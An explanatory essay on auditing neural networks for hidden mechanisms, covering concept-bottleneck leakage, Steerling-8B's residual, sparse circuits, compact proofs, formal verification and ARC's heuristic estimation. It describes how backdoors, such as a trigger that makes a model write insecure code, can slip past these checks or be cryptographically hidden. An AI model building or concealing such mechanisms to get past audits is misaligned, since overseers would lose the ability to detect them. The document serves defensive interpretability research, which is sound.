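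The guarantee applies to inputs on average. Even if the predictions agree on all 1,000 cases, the side channel could still change up to 0.3% of predictions, by the 3/n rule. The score also ignores changes in confidence. If the side channel raises the probability of "cat" from 51% to 99%, the two runs still count as agreeing.

Two runs can also agree often by chance when one answer is much more common than the other. If each run's answer is no on 90% of inputs, two independent runs would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of inputs. An auditor should compare the agreement score with this chance level.

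### How much of the predictive value comes from the concepts

Kalampalikis and colleagues' measure, Concept Channel Importance (CCI), divides the credit for the model's accuracy between the two channels. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. Let v(C) be the reduction in the model's loss when it has only the concepts, v(Z) the reduction when it has only the side channel, and v(CZ) the reduction when it has both. Each channel's credit is the average of what it contributes alone and what it adds to the other:

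φ(C) = ½ [v(C) + v(CZ) − v(Z)]

φ(Z) = ½ [v(Z) + v(CZ) − v(C)]

CCI = φ(C) / (φ(C) + φ(Z))

Suppose the concepts alone reduce the loss by 0.6, the side channel alone by 0.8, and both together by 1.0. The concepts get ½(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.4 and the side channel gets ½(0.8 + 0.4) = 0.6, so CCI is 40%.

Kalampalikis and colleagues recommend keeping CCI above 50%, but a model can meet this requirement even if its side channel could nearly replace the concepts. Subtracting the second formula from the first gives φ(C) − φ(Z) = v(C) − v(Z), so CCI is above 50% whenever the concepts alone perform better than the side channel alone. A model would therefore pass if the concepts alone achieved 91% of the full model's performance and the side channel alone achieved 90%.

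### Models use a side channel even when they don't need it

Debot and Marra tested several designs on two datasets. The first has 200,000 photographs of celebrities, labelled with features such as blond hair. The model has to use these to predict, for example, whether someone is young, but the labelled features don't contain enough information to answer such questions. In the second dataset, the model sees two handwritten digits and has to give their sum. The concepts here are the identities of the two digits, so they contain everything the model needs.

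Models trained only for accuracy had low independence scores on both datasets. On the digit sums, even models whose final step was flexible enough to compute the answer from the concepts scored low. Debot and Marra then added a training penalty for any difference between predictions with and without the side channel. With this penalty, the flexible models learned to add the digits accurately while hardly using the side channel.

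Models with a simple, readable final step could not do this. They were accurate only when they depended entirely on the side channel, and those independent of it were very inaccurate. Debot and Marra illustrate the problem with a question whose answer is yes when exactly one of two concepts, A and B, is present. No weighted sum of A and B can answer it. But if the side channel computes "A without B" and "B without A", the final step only has to add them. The side channel then holds no information that the concepts lack, but it does all the reasoning. Making the final step more readable can therefore move more of the computation into the side channel, which nobody can read.

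The penalty barely reduced accuracy on the photographs. The most accurate model with a linear final layer scored 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it. Without the penalty, many of the largest weights for predicting "young" were on unnamed side-channel numbers, whereas with it they were on features such as gray hair.

Kalampalikis and colleagues instead switch off the whole side channel at random during training. On photographs of birds with 112 labelled concepts, they removed concepts in groups to see when the side channel would take over. With a 10% probability of switching it off, CCI fell below 50% once about 40% of the concepts were gone. With an 80% probability, CCI stayed above 50% with only about a tenth of the concepts left. Debot and Marra tried a similar method on the celebrity photographs and found that it increased independence less than their penalty did.

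When Kalampalikis and colleagues corrected mistaken concepts by hand, models with a higher CCI improved more. Correcting concepts does little for a model that relies mainly on its side channel.

### Leakage through the named concepts

Both scores assume that the concept channel carries only what its labels describe. This assumption failed for an ordinary bottleneck in the clothing experiment. The bottleneck had no side channel, so it would score 100% on both measures. Under the assumption, its accuracy should have been at most about 60%, but it reached 91.2%.

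The extra accuracy came from leakage, in which concept estimates carry information beyond their labels. A concept is supposed to be present or absent, but the model passes a number between 0 and 1 to its final layer. For example, it could give "Tops" a strength of 0.97 for a T-shirt, 0.98 for a pullover and 0.99 for a shirt. A reader would take all three to mean "almost certainly a top", but the final layer can use the differences to tell the garments apart. It can also use slight activity in unrelated concepts, such as shoes. When Kalampalikis and colleagues replaced the estimates with the correct values, accuracy fell to about the 60% that the concepts can support.

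Passing on only a yes or no for each concept prevents most of this. Two designs that did so scored 52.3% and 57.7%. Debot and Marra rounded their own concept estimates for the same reason. Kalampalikis and colleagues kept the fractions but let each class depend only on the concepts relevant to it, so "T-shirt" could use only "Tops", and accuracy fell to 57.3%.

They define leakage as accuracy above the limit that a predictor with the correct concepts would reach, and count anything below that limit as zero. This can miss some leakage. If mistaken concepts lower a model's accuracy by five points and leakage raises it by three, the model ends up two points below the limit and its measured leakage is zero. The measure also requires knowing the limit, which is feasible when classifying ten kinds of clothing but not for a language model.

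### Steerling-8B

In February 2026, the company Guide Labs released an 8-billion-parameter language model built on these principles, with far more concepts than earlier bottleneck models. The announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), describes about 33,000 known concepts, which the company chose and labelled before training, and about 100,000 discovered concepts, which the model learned by itself. Whatever neither group captures goes into a residual.

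A transformer normally passes its last activation, h, straight to the output layer. Steerling first splits it in three:

h̄ = k + u + ε

Here k is the sum of the known concepts' directions, each multiplied by a strength between 0 and 1, and u is the same for the discovered concepts. The residual is what remains, ε = h − k − u. The output layer is linear, so the logit of any token y is an exact sum:

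logit(y) = k · W(y) + u · W(y) + ε · W(y)

where W(y) is the output layer's list of weights for that token. The first two terms split further into one contribution for each concept. In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts are active on any token, which is few enough for someone to read.

The company's announcement reports that over 84% of the contribution to each token in this design comes from the concept module. Its post *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* says less precisely that the design "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts", which is too strong because the formula has a third term.

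### What the 84% includes

The technical paper, Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, defines the score as

(|k · W(y)| + |u · W(y)|) / (|k · W(y)| + |u · W(y)| + |ε · W(y)|)

averaged over predictions on text held out from training. It was 85.1% after the main training run and 87.6% in the finished model. Discovered concepts count in full. The absolute values also mean that the score can mislead when contributions cancel, as with attribution graphs.

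A made-up example shows why it matters that the score combines both kinds of concept. Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens:

| Token | Known concepts | Discovered concepts | Residual | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 1 | 6 | 1 | 8 |
| "no" | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

The concept module supplies 7/8 (87.5%) of the logit for "yes". Without the residual, the logit for "yes" is still higher than the logit for "no", by 7 to 5. But the concepts that people defined in advance contribute more to "no" than to "yes", by 3 to 1, so the answer depends on the discovered concepts. An auditor could calculate the SIS for Steerling twice, first removing only the residual and then removing the discovered concepts as well. The second score would measure how often the known concepts are enough to determine the prediction.

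Guide Labs found that the share from concepts rises with the computing power used in training, which is encouraging. A forecast from smaller models put this share at 91.9% for Steerling, but the actual figure was 87.6%. The residual's share was therefore 12.4%, about one and a half times the forecast 8.1%.

### Where the constraint comes from

Since ε is defined as whatever the concepts miss, adding it back makes h̄ exactly equal to the original h, just as error nodes make an attribution graph match the model. h̄ would equal h even if the concept strengths were random numbers, so the match is not evidence that the model uses the concepts.

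To make the model use the concepts, Guide Labs randomly dropped the residual during training, at a rate of 10% in the main run and 30% in a shorter final phase, so the model had to learn to predict without it. Guide Labs also tried removing the residual entirely from a model with about a billion parameters. The share from concepts was then 100% by definition, but the model was clearly worse. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation from four options, it scored about 31%, compared with 36% for the same model with a residual. Guessing would give 25%, so removing the residual eliminated nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing. Guide Labs kept the residual for this reason.

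Guide Labs reports that removing the residual from the finished Steerling has only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is compatible with the previous result, because the finished model was trained with a residual and also trained to work without it. The small effect is good evidence that the residual does little on those tests. It is weaker evidence about open-ended writing, because small errors in the logits can leave a choice among four answers unchanged, and weaker still about rare inputs.

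### What the discovered concepts are

During training, the discovered concepts have a specific target:

u* = h − k*

where k* is the sum of the known concepts that the labels say are present. So the discovered concepts learn to reconstruct whatever the known ones leave over, and the training term for this is the squared error, as in an SAE. This term also adjusts only the discovered concepts. It doesn't push the rest of the model to become easier to describe.

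The discovered concepts' directions are also tightly packed. To save memory, Guide Labs builds all 101,196 of them from 256 shared directions, so u can vary in only 256 of the activation's 4,096 dimensions. Many different combinations of concepts could therefore produce the same u. The total contribution of the discovered concepts is exact, but how it divides among them depends on the combination that training happened to produce. SAE dictionaries have the same problem when different runs divide a shared structure differently.

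Many discovered concepts seem to be readable. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) names each one by finding the tokens whose logits it raises most. Examples include British spellings, the word "you" in six languages, and broken Unicode characters. A language model rated how clear each concept was from its top tokens, and most known and discovered concepts scored 7 or 8 out of 10. On a measure calculated from Steerling-8B's own representations, known concepts mostly scored 0.35 to 0.45 and discovered ones 0.20 to 0.30.

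These labels describe what a concept does to the output, not what activates it. Suppose a discovered concept raises the logits of words used to approve payments. "Payment approval" would be a fair label, even if the concept activated only when an invoice contained a particular account number. An auditor would also need to examine the inputs that activate the concept, just as with an SAE feature, and would have the same trouble finding a rare trigger.

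Another training term penalises linear correlation between the known and discovered parts so that they don't duplicate each other, which makes attribution cleaner. But Debot and Marra point out that keeping a side channel distinct from the concepts doesn't limit how much the model relies on it, because information unrelated to any concept can still pass through it.

Part of Steerling's remainder is therefore now classed as discovered concepts. This is some improvement over an unlabelled residual, because these concepts have labels that can be checked. An auditor should still count discovered concepts as unexplained until someone has tested their labels.

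### Leakage in Steerling's known concepts

The known concepts can also leak, meaning that they carry information their labels don't mention. Guide Labs acknowledges this and gives the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The contribution of "sports" to a logit would still be exact, but its label would be incomplete.

The way the company labels its data leaves room for this. A label says that a concept appears somewhere in a passage, usually about 150 tokens of web text, but not where. Training combines the strengths s on the individual tokens into one probability for the passage:

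1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − s₁₅₀)

A strength of 0.95 on one token and zero on the rest gives 95%, and so does a strength of 0.02 on all 150 tokens. The labels are the same for these patterns and the many others between them, so the model could use the choice of pattern to carry other information.

To discourage leakage, Guide Labs often replaced the model's estimates of the known concepts with the labelled values during training. In a small-scale test, phasing this out completely made the directions of the known concepts match their labels less well, with an average rating from a language model of about 2.6 out of 5 instead of 3.7. In the main run, the company kept the replacement rate at 50% or more until the final stage, when it phased the replacement out. The finished model scored 3.77, so there was no sign of the same decline. But this score measures how well a concept's label matches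 the tokens the concept promotes, not what else the concept's strength might convey.

### The transformer before the bottleneck

The concept module makes up about 4% of Steerling's parameters. Most of the rest belong to a 32-layer transformer that computes h from the text and is as opaque as any other transformer. Guide Labs says that its guarantee covers particular questions about an output, and that it doesn't claim people can understand every neuron or attention head.

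A hidden mechanism can act before the module splits h. For example, someone might have trained the model to write insecure code whenever a prompt mentions a certain company. The transformer could recognise the name in an early layer and adjust h accordingly. When the module then splits h, the visible contributions might come from concepts for Python, databases and passwords, which an auditor would expect in an honest answer. These contributions would add up exactly to the logits, but the list would not include the company.

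An early steering test suggests that the transformer doesn't necessarily use the concepts as its own units of computation. Guide Labs took a checkpoint from late in the main run, when the share of each prediction credited to concepts had risen to about 85%, and added a chosen concept's direction to the activations in earlier layers. For roughly a third of the concepts, the concept's strength at the bottleneck stayed near zero however strong the addition was. The company fixed much of this by training the model to respond to such additions. The average score for how strongly the chosen concept appeared in the text then rose from 1.07 to 1.25 on a scale from 0 to 2. The result from before this training is more useful to an auditor who wants to know how the original model used its concepts.

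### Sparse weights

Other designs try to make the inside of the network readable instead of its last step. OpenAI's *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (November 2025) describes small language models trained on Python code with nearly all their weights fixed at zero. Each neuron has only a few connections, so a person can follow them.

For each of several simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest set of components that could do the task while holding every other component at its average value over ordinary training text. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the resulting circuit, one neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies that distinction to the end of the string. Removing these components from the full model stopped it from doing the task. Circuits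 in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same language modelling performance.

Unlike Steerling's residual, the remainder here is absent during the test, so it can't contribute anything that varies with the input. A circuit that still works must therefore contain enough to do the task, although averages can still make a constant contribution, as they did in the names task.

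The researchers remove the remainder only during the test. Users still run the whole model, including the parts the researchers held at their average values, because a circuit that closes strings can't do anything else. Removing the remainder permanently would require finding circuits for every task the model should perform and running only those. Sparse models also take more compute to train to the same ability. The OpenAI researchers had not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, which is tiny by current standards.

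### Splitting the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition starts from a finished network and splits its weights into simple parts. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey train the parts to add up to the original weights:

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

This condition is easy to meet, since any P₁ works if P₂ is defined as W − P₁. It is harder to meet the other condition, that each input should need only a few parts. A second small network estimates which ones. The method then multiplies each of the other parts by a random number between 0 and 1 and checks that the output barely changes. If a supposedly irrelevant part matters, some of these random reductions should change the output noticeably.

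The absolute-value network from earlier makes a good example. Its two neurons receive the input multiplied by 1 and −1, so the weights split naturally into

(1, −1) = (1, 0) + (0, −1)

Positive inputs need only the first part, and negative inputs only the second.

Decomposing the weights can reveal parts of the network that activation-based methods can miss. An SAE trained only on positive inputs gets no training signal to represent the second neuron, which is never active on those inputs. The weights leading to that neuron exist whether or not it activates, so a decomposition that adds up to W has to include them. If they form a separate part that no test input needs, an auditor can look for inputs that would use it.

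The method doesn't guarantee that the weights for negative numbers will form a separate part, though. With only positive inputs, the single part (1, −1) explains the data just as well, because each input still needs only one part. An auditor who named that part from the test results would call it something like "passes positive numbers through", so the list would include the weights for negative numbers under a label that doesn't mention them.

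## Proving a bound on the unexplained part

An auditor can prove that the absolute-value network computes |x| for every number without testing any inputs. Only the first neuron contributes when x is zero or positive, and only the second when x is negative, which covers all possibilities. Unlike a statistical certificate, this proof doesn't depend on which inputs the auditor drew, so it has no 5% chance of being wrong.

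Now suppose the network has a third part that nobody understands. If the auditor can show from the weights that this part never changes the output by more than 0.1, the output is within 0.1 of |x| for every x. The auditor can prove such a bound without knowing what the part does, but for real networks the provable bound is often far larger than the part's true effect.

### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this on small transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 transformers, each from a different random seed, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had one attention head and no MLP layers, and the average accuracy was 99.92%.

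There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, which is few enough to run each model on all of them. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. If each input had ten numbers instead of four, there would be about 10¹⁸ possible inputs.

To get a shorter proof, Gross and colleagues write a program that reads a model's weights and returns a number. They then prove that, for any model with this architecture, the number can't exceed that model's true accuracy. Running the program on a model completes the proof for that model, and the proof's length is roughly the number of operations the program performs.

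To design these programs, they first worked out how the models solve the task. The attention head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. Each increase of 1 in a number's value multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so 50 gets about 3.4 times as much as 49. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

The first shortcut relies on the head's output being a weighted average. Suppose the input is 50, 7, 33, 20. If the model answers correctly when both middle numbers are 7, when both are 33, and in a few similar cases, it must also answer correctly when one is 7 and the other is 33. The program therefore needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers, assuming the worst order for each. This takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force.

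| What the program checks | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Pairs of numbers, with a correction for shared terms | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Pairs of numbers, without the correction | 2 million | 34.9% |

The correction in the third row reduces a common loss of accuracy in proofs. Suppose one part of a network adds 0 to the right answer's lead when the largest number is even and 10 when it is odd, and another part does the reverse. The lead is always 10, but taking the worst case for each part separately gives 0 + 0 = 0, because it treats the same number as even in one part and odd in the other. Gross and colleagues avoided much of this loss by moving the predictable portion of one part into the other before finding the worst case.

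Even the 95.3% guarantee doesn't rule out a hidden mechanism. It allows wrong answers on about 790,000 inputs, although the models get only about 13,000 wrong on average. The guarantee could still hold if a hidden mechanism changed the answer on 100,000 inputs. Here the auditor could run the model on the inputs that the program failed to confirm, but with a large model there would be far too many to run.

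Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a "pessimal ablation", in which the unexplained parts take whatever values would do the most harm. Mean ablation and causal scrubbing replace those parts with ordinary values, so leaving out a component that happens to be harmless on the test inputs doesn't lower the explanation's score, whereas in a proof it always loosens the bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a general way to grade explanations. Each explanation is turned into a program that bounds the model's performance, and is graded on how tight the bound is and how little computation it takes.

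The results on the small transformers support this use. Proofs that relied on more understanding were generally shorter, and among proofs of the same length, the bound tended to be tighter for models that fitted the explanation more closely. But Gross and colleagues didn't find a much shorter way to check the step where the head copies a number, and they suspect this is partly because they don't understand how the weights carry it out.

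### Why worst-case errors grow

Suppose the right answer leads by 10, and 400 unexplained connections each raise or lower this lead by 0.1. If their signs are unrelated, most of the changes cancel, and the total is typically about

0.1 × √400 = 2

The lead would disappear only in a five-standard-deviation event, which has odds of about 1 in 3.5 million. But in the worst case, all 400 connections lower the lead, by a total of 40. Unless the auditor can prove that no input makes the signs line up, they can't prove that the model's answer is ever right.

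Errors grow even faster when matrices are multiplied together. The attention scores in these transformers depend on a product of four matrices. Suppose each consists of an understood part of size 10 and a leftover part of size 1. The worst-case error from ignoring the leftovers is

(10 + 1)⁴ − 10⁴ = 4,641

which is nearly half of the understood product, 10,000. If the understood parts line up so that leftovers only ever multiply other leftovers, the true error is at most 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1.

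Gross and colleagues ran into much the same problem. When they simplified the matrices one at a time, the provable error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the resulting accuracy bound was worthless. They could have avoided this by multiplying out the matrices in full, but they were trying to save that computation. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors don't build up across a network's layers. If so, the problem would be worse in deeper networks than in their one-layer models.

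Later work has extended compact proofs to MLP layers. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies networks that add numbers and keep the remainder, as on a clock face. Testing an MLP layer on every input takes a number of operations proportional to the number of inputs times the number of weights. The paper's goal is to reduce this to a number proportional to their sum. With 10,000 inputs and a million weights, that would be about a million operations instead of ten billion.

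*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that researchers have obtained useful bounds for modular addition and for a more general family of mathematical operations. More detailed explanations gave better bounds there too. But people had to write these proofs by hand, which is the main obstacle to using them on larger models. The paper suggests starting from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE whose features can span several layers. A general procedure for turning crosscoders into proofs would work for any model that has a crosscoder. The procedure would still have to bound the crosscoder's worst-case reconstruction error.

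### Circuits with provable guarantees

Other researchers prove claims about a small region of inputs instead of all of them. Existing verification software can determine whether any input in a region makes a network break a stated rule. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use it to find circuits that satisfy

‖circuit(z) − network(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in the region

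where the rest of the network is held at zero when the circuit runs. The region consists of all the images within a small distance of some chosen ones. They join the network to a copy of the circuit, feed both the same image, and ask the verifier to bound the difference between the outputs. Starting with the whole network, they try removing one component at a time and make the removal permanent only if the verifier confirms that the guarantee still holds.

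This directly bounds the unexplained part. Nothing outside the circuit can move the output by more than δ anywhere in the region, whether or not anyone knows what it does. A hidden mechanism could still be inside the circuit, but the auditor would have far fewer components to examine.

Hadad and colleagues compared this with the same search using sampled images in place of the verifier. They tested 100 circuits for each set of images:

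| Images | Sampling circuits that held throughout the region | Average size, sampling | Average size, provable | Average time, provable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

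All the provable circuits held, by construction. On average, they had only about one to three more components than the circuits found by sampling, so the sampling search had usually left out very little, but enough to break the match somewhere in the region. The sampling search took less than a second.

A second guarantee makes the choice of ablation much less arbitrary. Hadad and colleagues let the rest of the network take any combination of values it could produce on images in the region, rather than fixing it at zero or its average. They require the circuit to stay within δ of the network for every such combination. Only 33% to 63% of circuits found with zero or mean ablation met this standard.

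If both guarantees hold together and the range of allowed values is wide enough, adding components to a circuit can never break the match. This makes it much easier to rule out small circuits. Suppose the match breaks when A and B are both removed from the full network, when C alone is removed, and when D and E are both removed. Every circuit that works must then contain C, at least one of A and B, and at least one of D and E. It therefore has at least three components, so the auditor can rule out every smaller circuit without testing any of them. When the only standard is a success rate on sampled prompts, attention heads that counteract one another prevent this shortcut.

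The networks are small image models of the kind used in verification competitions, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification doesn't yet scale to state-of-the-art models. The size of the region is just as restrictive, since a region that allows only slight changes to each pixel excludes a sticker on a traffic sign, which changes a few pixels a lot. It is even less clear what region would suit a language model, because adding a trigger phrase to a prompt is not a small change of this kind.

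### Estimating instead of proving

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, doubts that proofs will ever work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that the difficulty is having to prove a lack of structure. For example, nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, but mathematicians expect it because they see no sign of a pattern that would favour one digit.

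ARC proposes to allow this sort of reasoning about networks. In a heuristic explanation, one assumes that things are unrelated until someone points out a relationship, and then revises the estimate. In the example with 400 connections, the first estimate of their total effect would be zero, give or take 2. If someone then noticed that 300 of them always lower the lead, the estimate would become −30, give or take 1.

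Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, applied this approach to the task of finding the largest number. The analysis roughly follows the 95.3% proof but approximates the errors instead of assuming the worst case. According to ARC, its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds are.

However, the estimate can be wrong without warning. The default assumption would leave out any connection that nobody has pointed out, including an undiscovered mechanism. ARC hopes to deal with this by searching for structure so thoroughly that little remains to be found, which requires a way to tell when an explanation is complete.

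### Surprise accounting

ARC's measure of completeness is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a correct guess about a fair coin toss carries one bit. The first term measures the surprise in all the facts about the network that someone had to look up to write the explanation. The second measures how surprising the network's behaviour would still be to someone who knew only those facts. A longer explanation is better only if it reduces the second term by more than it increases the first.

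ARC's example is a logic circuit with eight yes-or-no inputs and two halves that feed into a final OR gate. It outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations.

| Explanation | Bits to state it | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half is an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

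Without an explanation, each TRUE is as unpredictable as a coin toss and takes one bit to account for. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs, so knowing about the gate reduces this to log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits, per input. Knowing the pattern of NOT gates reduces the total by barely more bits than it takes to describe the pattern. But combined with the pattern of AND and OR gates, it shows that the two halves of the circuit always give opposite answers, so the OR of the two is always TRUE.

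ARC compares the total with the amount of selection that went into producing the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. A dictionary of features has no such stopping point, so this comparison would be a real advance for auditors, but so far it works only on tiny networks.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *AlgZoo* is a collection of such networks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. One has 10 parameters and finds the smaller of two numbers, with an error rate of about 1 in 13,000. ARC's explanation uses 14 bits for the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 bits for comparing pairs of coefficients, and 22 bits for the near-equality of the coefficients within each of two other pairs, which match to within about 1 part in 2,048. The total is 40 bits, which ARC thinks plausibly matches the amount of selection done by training.

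ARC also more or less understands a network with 32 parameters. The next one it studied closely finds the second-largest of ten numbers. It has 16 hidden neurons and 432 parameters, and Steerling-8B has nearly 20 million times as many parameters. The researchers worked out approximately what five of the 16 neurons compute, but they couldn't untangle the dense connections of most of the others.

### Estimating very rare outputs

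ARC now puts less emphasis on complete understanding than on estimating particular quantities, such as the probability that a model does something catastrophic. *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example. Suppose an output counts as catastrophic only if three things are true of it, each has a probability of one in a million, and an analysis of the network shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

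10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Finding even one example by random testing would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the three separate probabilities takes about three million.

The estimate assumes that the three events are independent. If a hidden mechanism makes all three happen together on one input in ten million, the true probability is at least 10⁻⁷, which is 100 billion times the estimate. Each event could still have a probability of one in a million, so measuring the three probabilities separately would not reveal the error.

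The most developed result is by Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They estimate the average output of a particular MLP with random weights, without running any inputs through it. They start from the known bell curve that the inputs follow, calculate the distribution of activations in the first layer, use it to calculate the distribution in the second, and so on.

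The first step is easy to do by hand. If x and y are random numbers from a standard bell curve, ReLU(x) and ReLU(y) each average 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, so 2 ReLU(x) − ReLU(y) also averages about 0.4. In later layers, the activations are correlated and no longer follow a bell curve exactly, so Wu and colleagues also track cumulants, which include the mean and covariance and describe how far a distribution departs from a bell curve.

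In networks 256 neurons wide with two hidden layers, the paper's best methods had a mean squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling did with the same computation. With four hidden layers, their error was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

They then tested how well the method estimates the probability that an output exceeds a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples would take. If none of that many samples exceeded the threshold, the 3/n rule would rule out only rates above about 0.05%. Their method had a relative error under 30% for probabilities near two in a million, and it beat all the alternatives they tried for probabilities down to about two in a hundred million.

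These results are for random networks, which are a favourable case because their weights are unrelated, as the estimate assumes. Wu and colleagues' guarantees are also averages over random networks, so they don't cover a particular network that someone chose to make the estimate fail. Wu and colleagues expect that estimates for trained and adversarially chosen networks will require information about how the weights were produced.

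Other work has broadened the approach but has not yet closed this gap. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods that are competitive with sampling on several mathematical problems, such as estimating how many solutions a random logic puzzle has. In 2025, ARC also reported substantial progress on two-layer networks with one trained layer. The talk *Low probability estimation* describes earlier experiments in which methods that used a model's internals estimated the probability of rare outputs better than simple sampling did.

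The Alignment Research Center has since launched a public contest to improve its estimates for random MLPs. One participant, jamesrahenry, wrote in *Predicting a network without running* that careful sampling was still the best approach in the first phase.

Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC, assessed its plan in *Returning to ARC* (2026). The plan depends on two bets: that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, and that finding the explanation isn't much harder than producing the phenomenon. Christiano thinks the first is very likely true and the second less than 50% likely, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

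David Matolcsi, who has worked with ARC, doubted that anyone knew how to divide a limited explanation among the many things a network does. According to a later reply quoted with this objection in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, the current plan no longer seems to need such a division.

### What no method can do for every network

No efficient method is likely to settle whether an arbitrary network has a hidden mechanism. Deciding whether any input makes a logic circuit output TRUE is a famously hard problem, and nobody knows a method that is fast on every circuit. Neural networks can imitate logic circuits. For example, when a and b are each 0 or 1, ReLU(a + b − 1) acts as an AND gate because it is 1 only if both are 1. A method that could quickly decide whether a given network can produce a given output, for every network, would therefore solve the circuit problem quickly too.

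Searching for the smallest circuit inside a network is also hard, because there are so many subsets of components to consider. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied the computational complexity of circuit discovery, and Hadad and colleagues adopt one of the more modest goals from that paper, a circuit that works but has at least one component whose removal would break it. Finding such a circuit takes about ten checks for 1,000 components. Making sure that no single component can be removed can take up to a million checks, and a circuit that passes may still work if two components are removed at once.

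These results concern the hardest cases. A separate question is whether a network that never misbehaves must have a reason for it that someone could check. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* states a conjecture about this for reversible circuits that take and return 3n bits, where every output comes from exactly one input. The conjecture concerns circuits in which no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. This property resembles an auditor's claim that a certain kind of input never produces a certain kind of output.

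A circuit would almost never have this property by chance. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. The expected number of such cases is about 1,024, and the probability of there being none is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.

The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program which reads a circuit and a short piece of advice about its structure, and that some advice makes the program accept for every circuit with the property, but no advice does for 99% of random circuits. Changing 99% to 100% would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists think is false. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that with one further assumption, the conjecture implies stronger versions of itself.

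In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) look for neural networks that could replace random circuits. They prove that wide random networks have nearly independent outputs if their activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. Tanh meets this condition, but ReLU must be shifted to meet it.

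Even if the conjecture is true, an auditor would get less than a proof. The program may accept some circuits that lack the property, because it checks only whether a circuit's structure makes the property plausible. The conjecture also guarantees only that good advice exists, and people may be unable to find it. If the conjecture is false, some networks might behave well on every input for no reason that anyone could check, and ARC has said this could lead it to change direction.

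The limit is stricter when someone hides a behaviour deliberately. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can hide some behaviours so that no one who has only the finished network can find them efficiently. The Alignment Research Center discusses this limit in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, and its paper *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano et al., 2024) studies a formal version of the backdoor problem.

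A defender can sometimes guard against a hidden mechanism without finding it. If the model's normal behaviour is simple enough to relearn from trusted examples, the defender can train a second model on them and treat any disagreement between the two models as a warning. This works less well for behaviour that is difficult or impossible to relearn, which includes most of what makes a frontier model useful.

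These limits rule out an efficient method that finds every hidden mechanism in every possible network. They don't show that ordinary training produces the hardest networks to check. Factoring large numbers is thought to be hard in general, but some, such as a million, are easy to factor, and cryptographers have to choose their numbers carefully to make the problem hard. Similarly, a developer who isn't trying to conceal anything may train a model whose mechanisms are much easier to find. An auditor needs empirical evidence that this is true of the training process in question.

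The auditor's task also depends on who trained the network. Someone who receives finished weights from an untrusted supplier has to consider that the supplier may have hidden a mechanism deliberately. A developer auditing its own model can keep the training data and intermediate versions and watch mechanisms form. ARC plans to use this advantage by recording structure as training adds it to the weights. According to *A Mike's-Eye View*, however, ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to identify such structure and use it in an estimate.

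## Testing the method on networks with planted mechanisms

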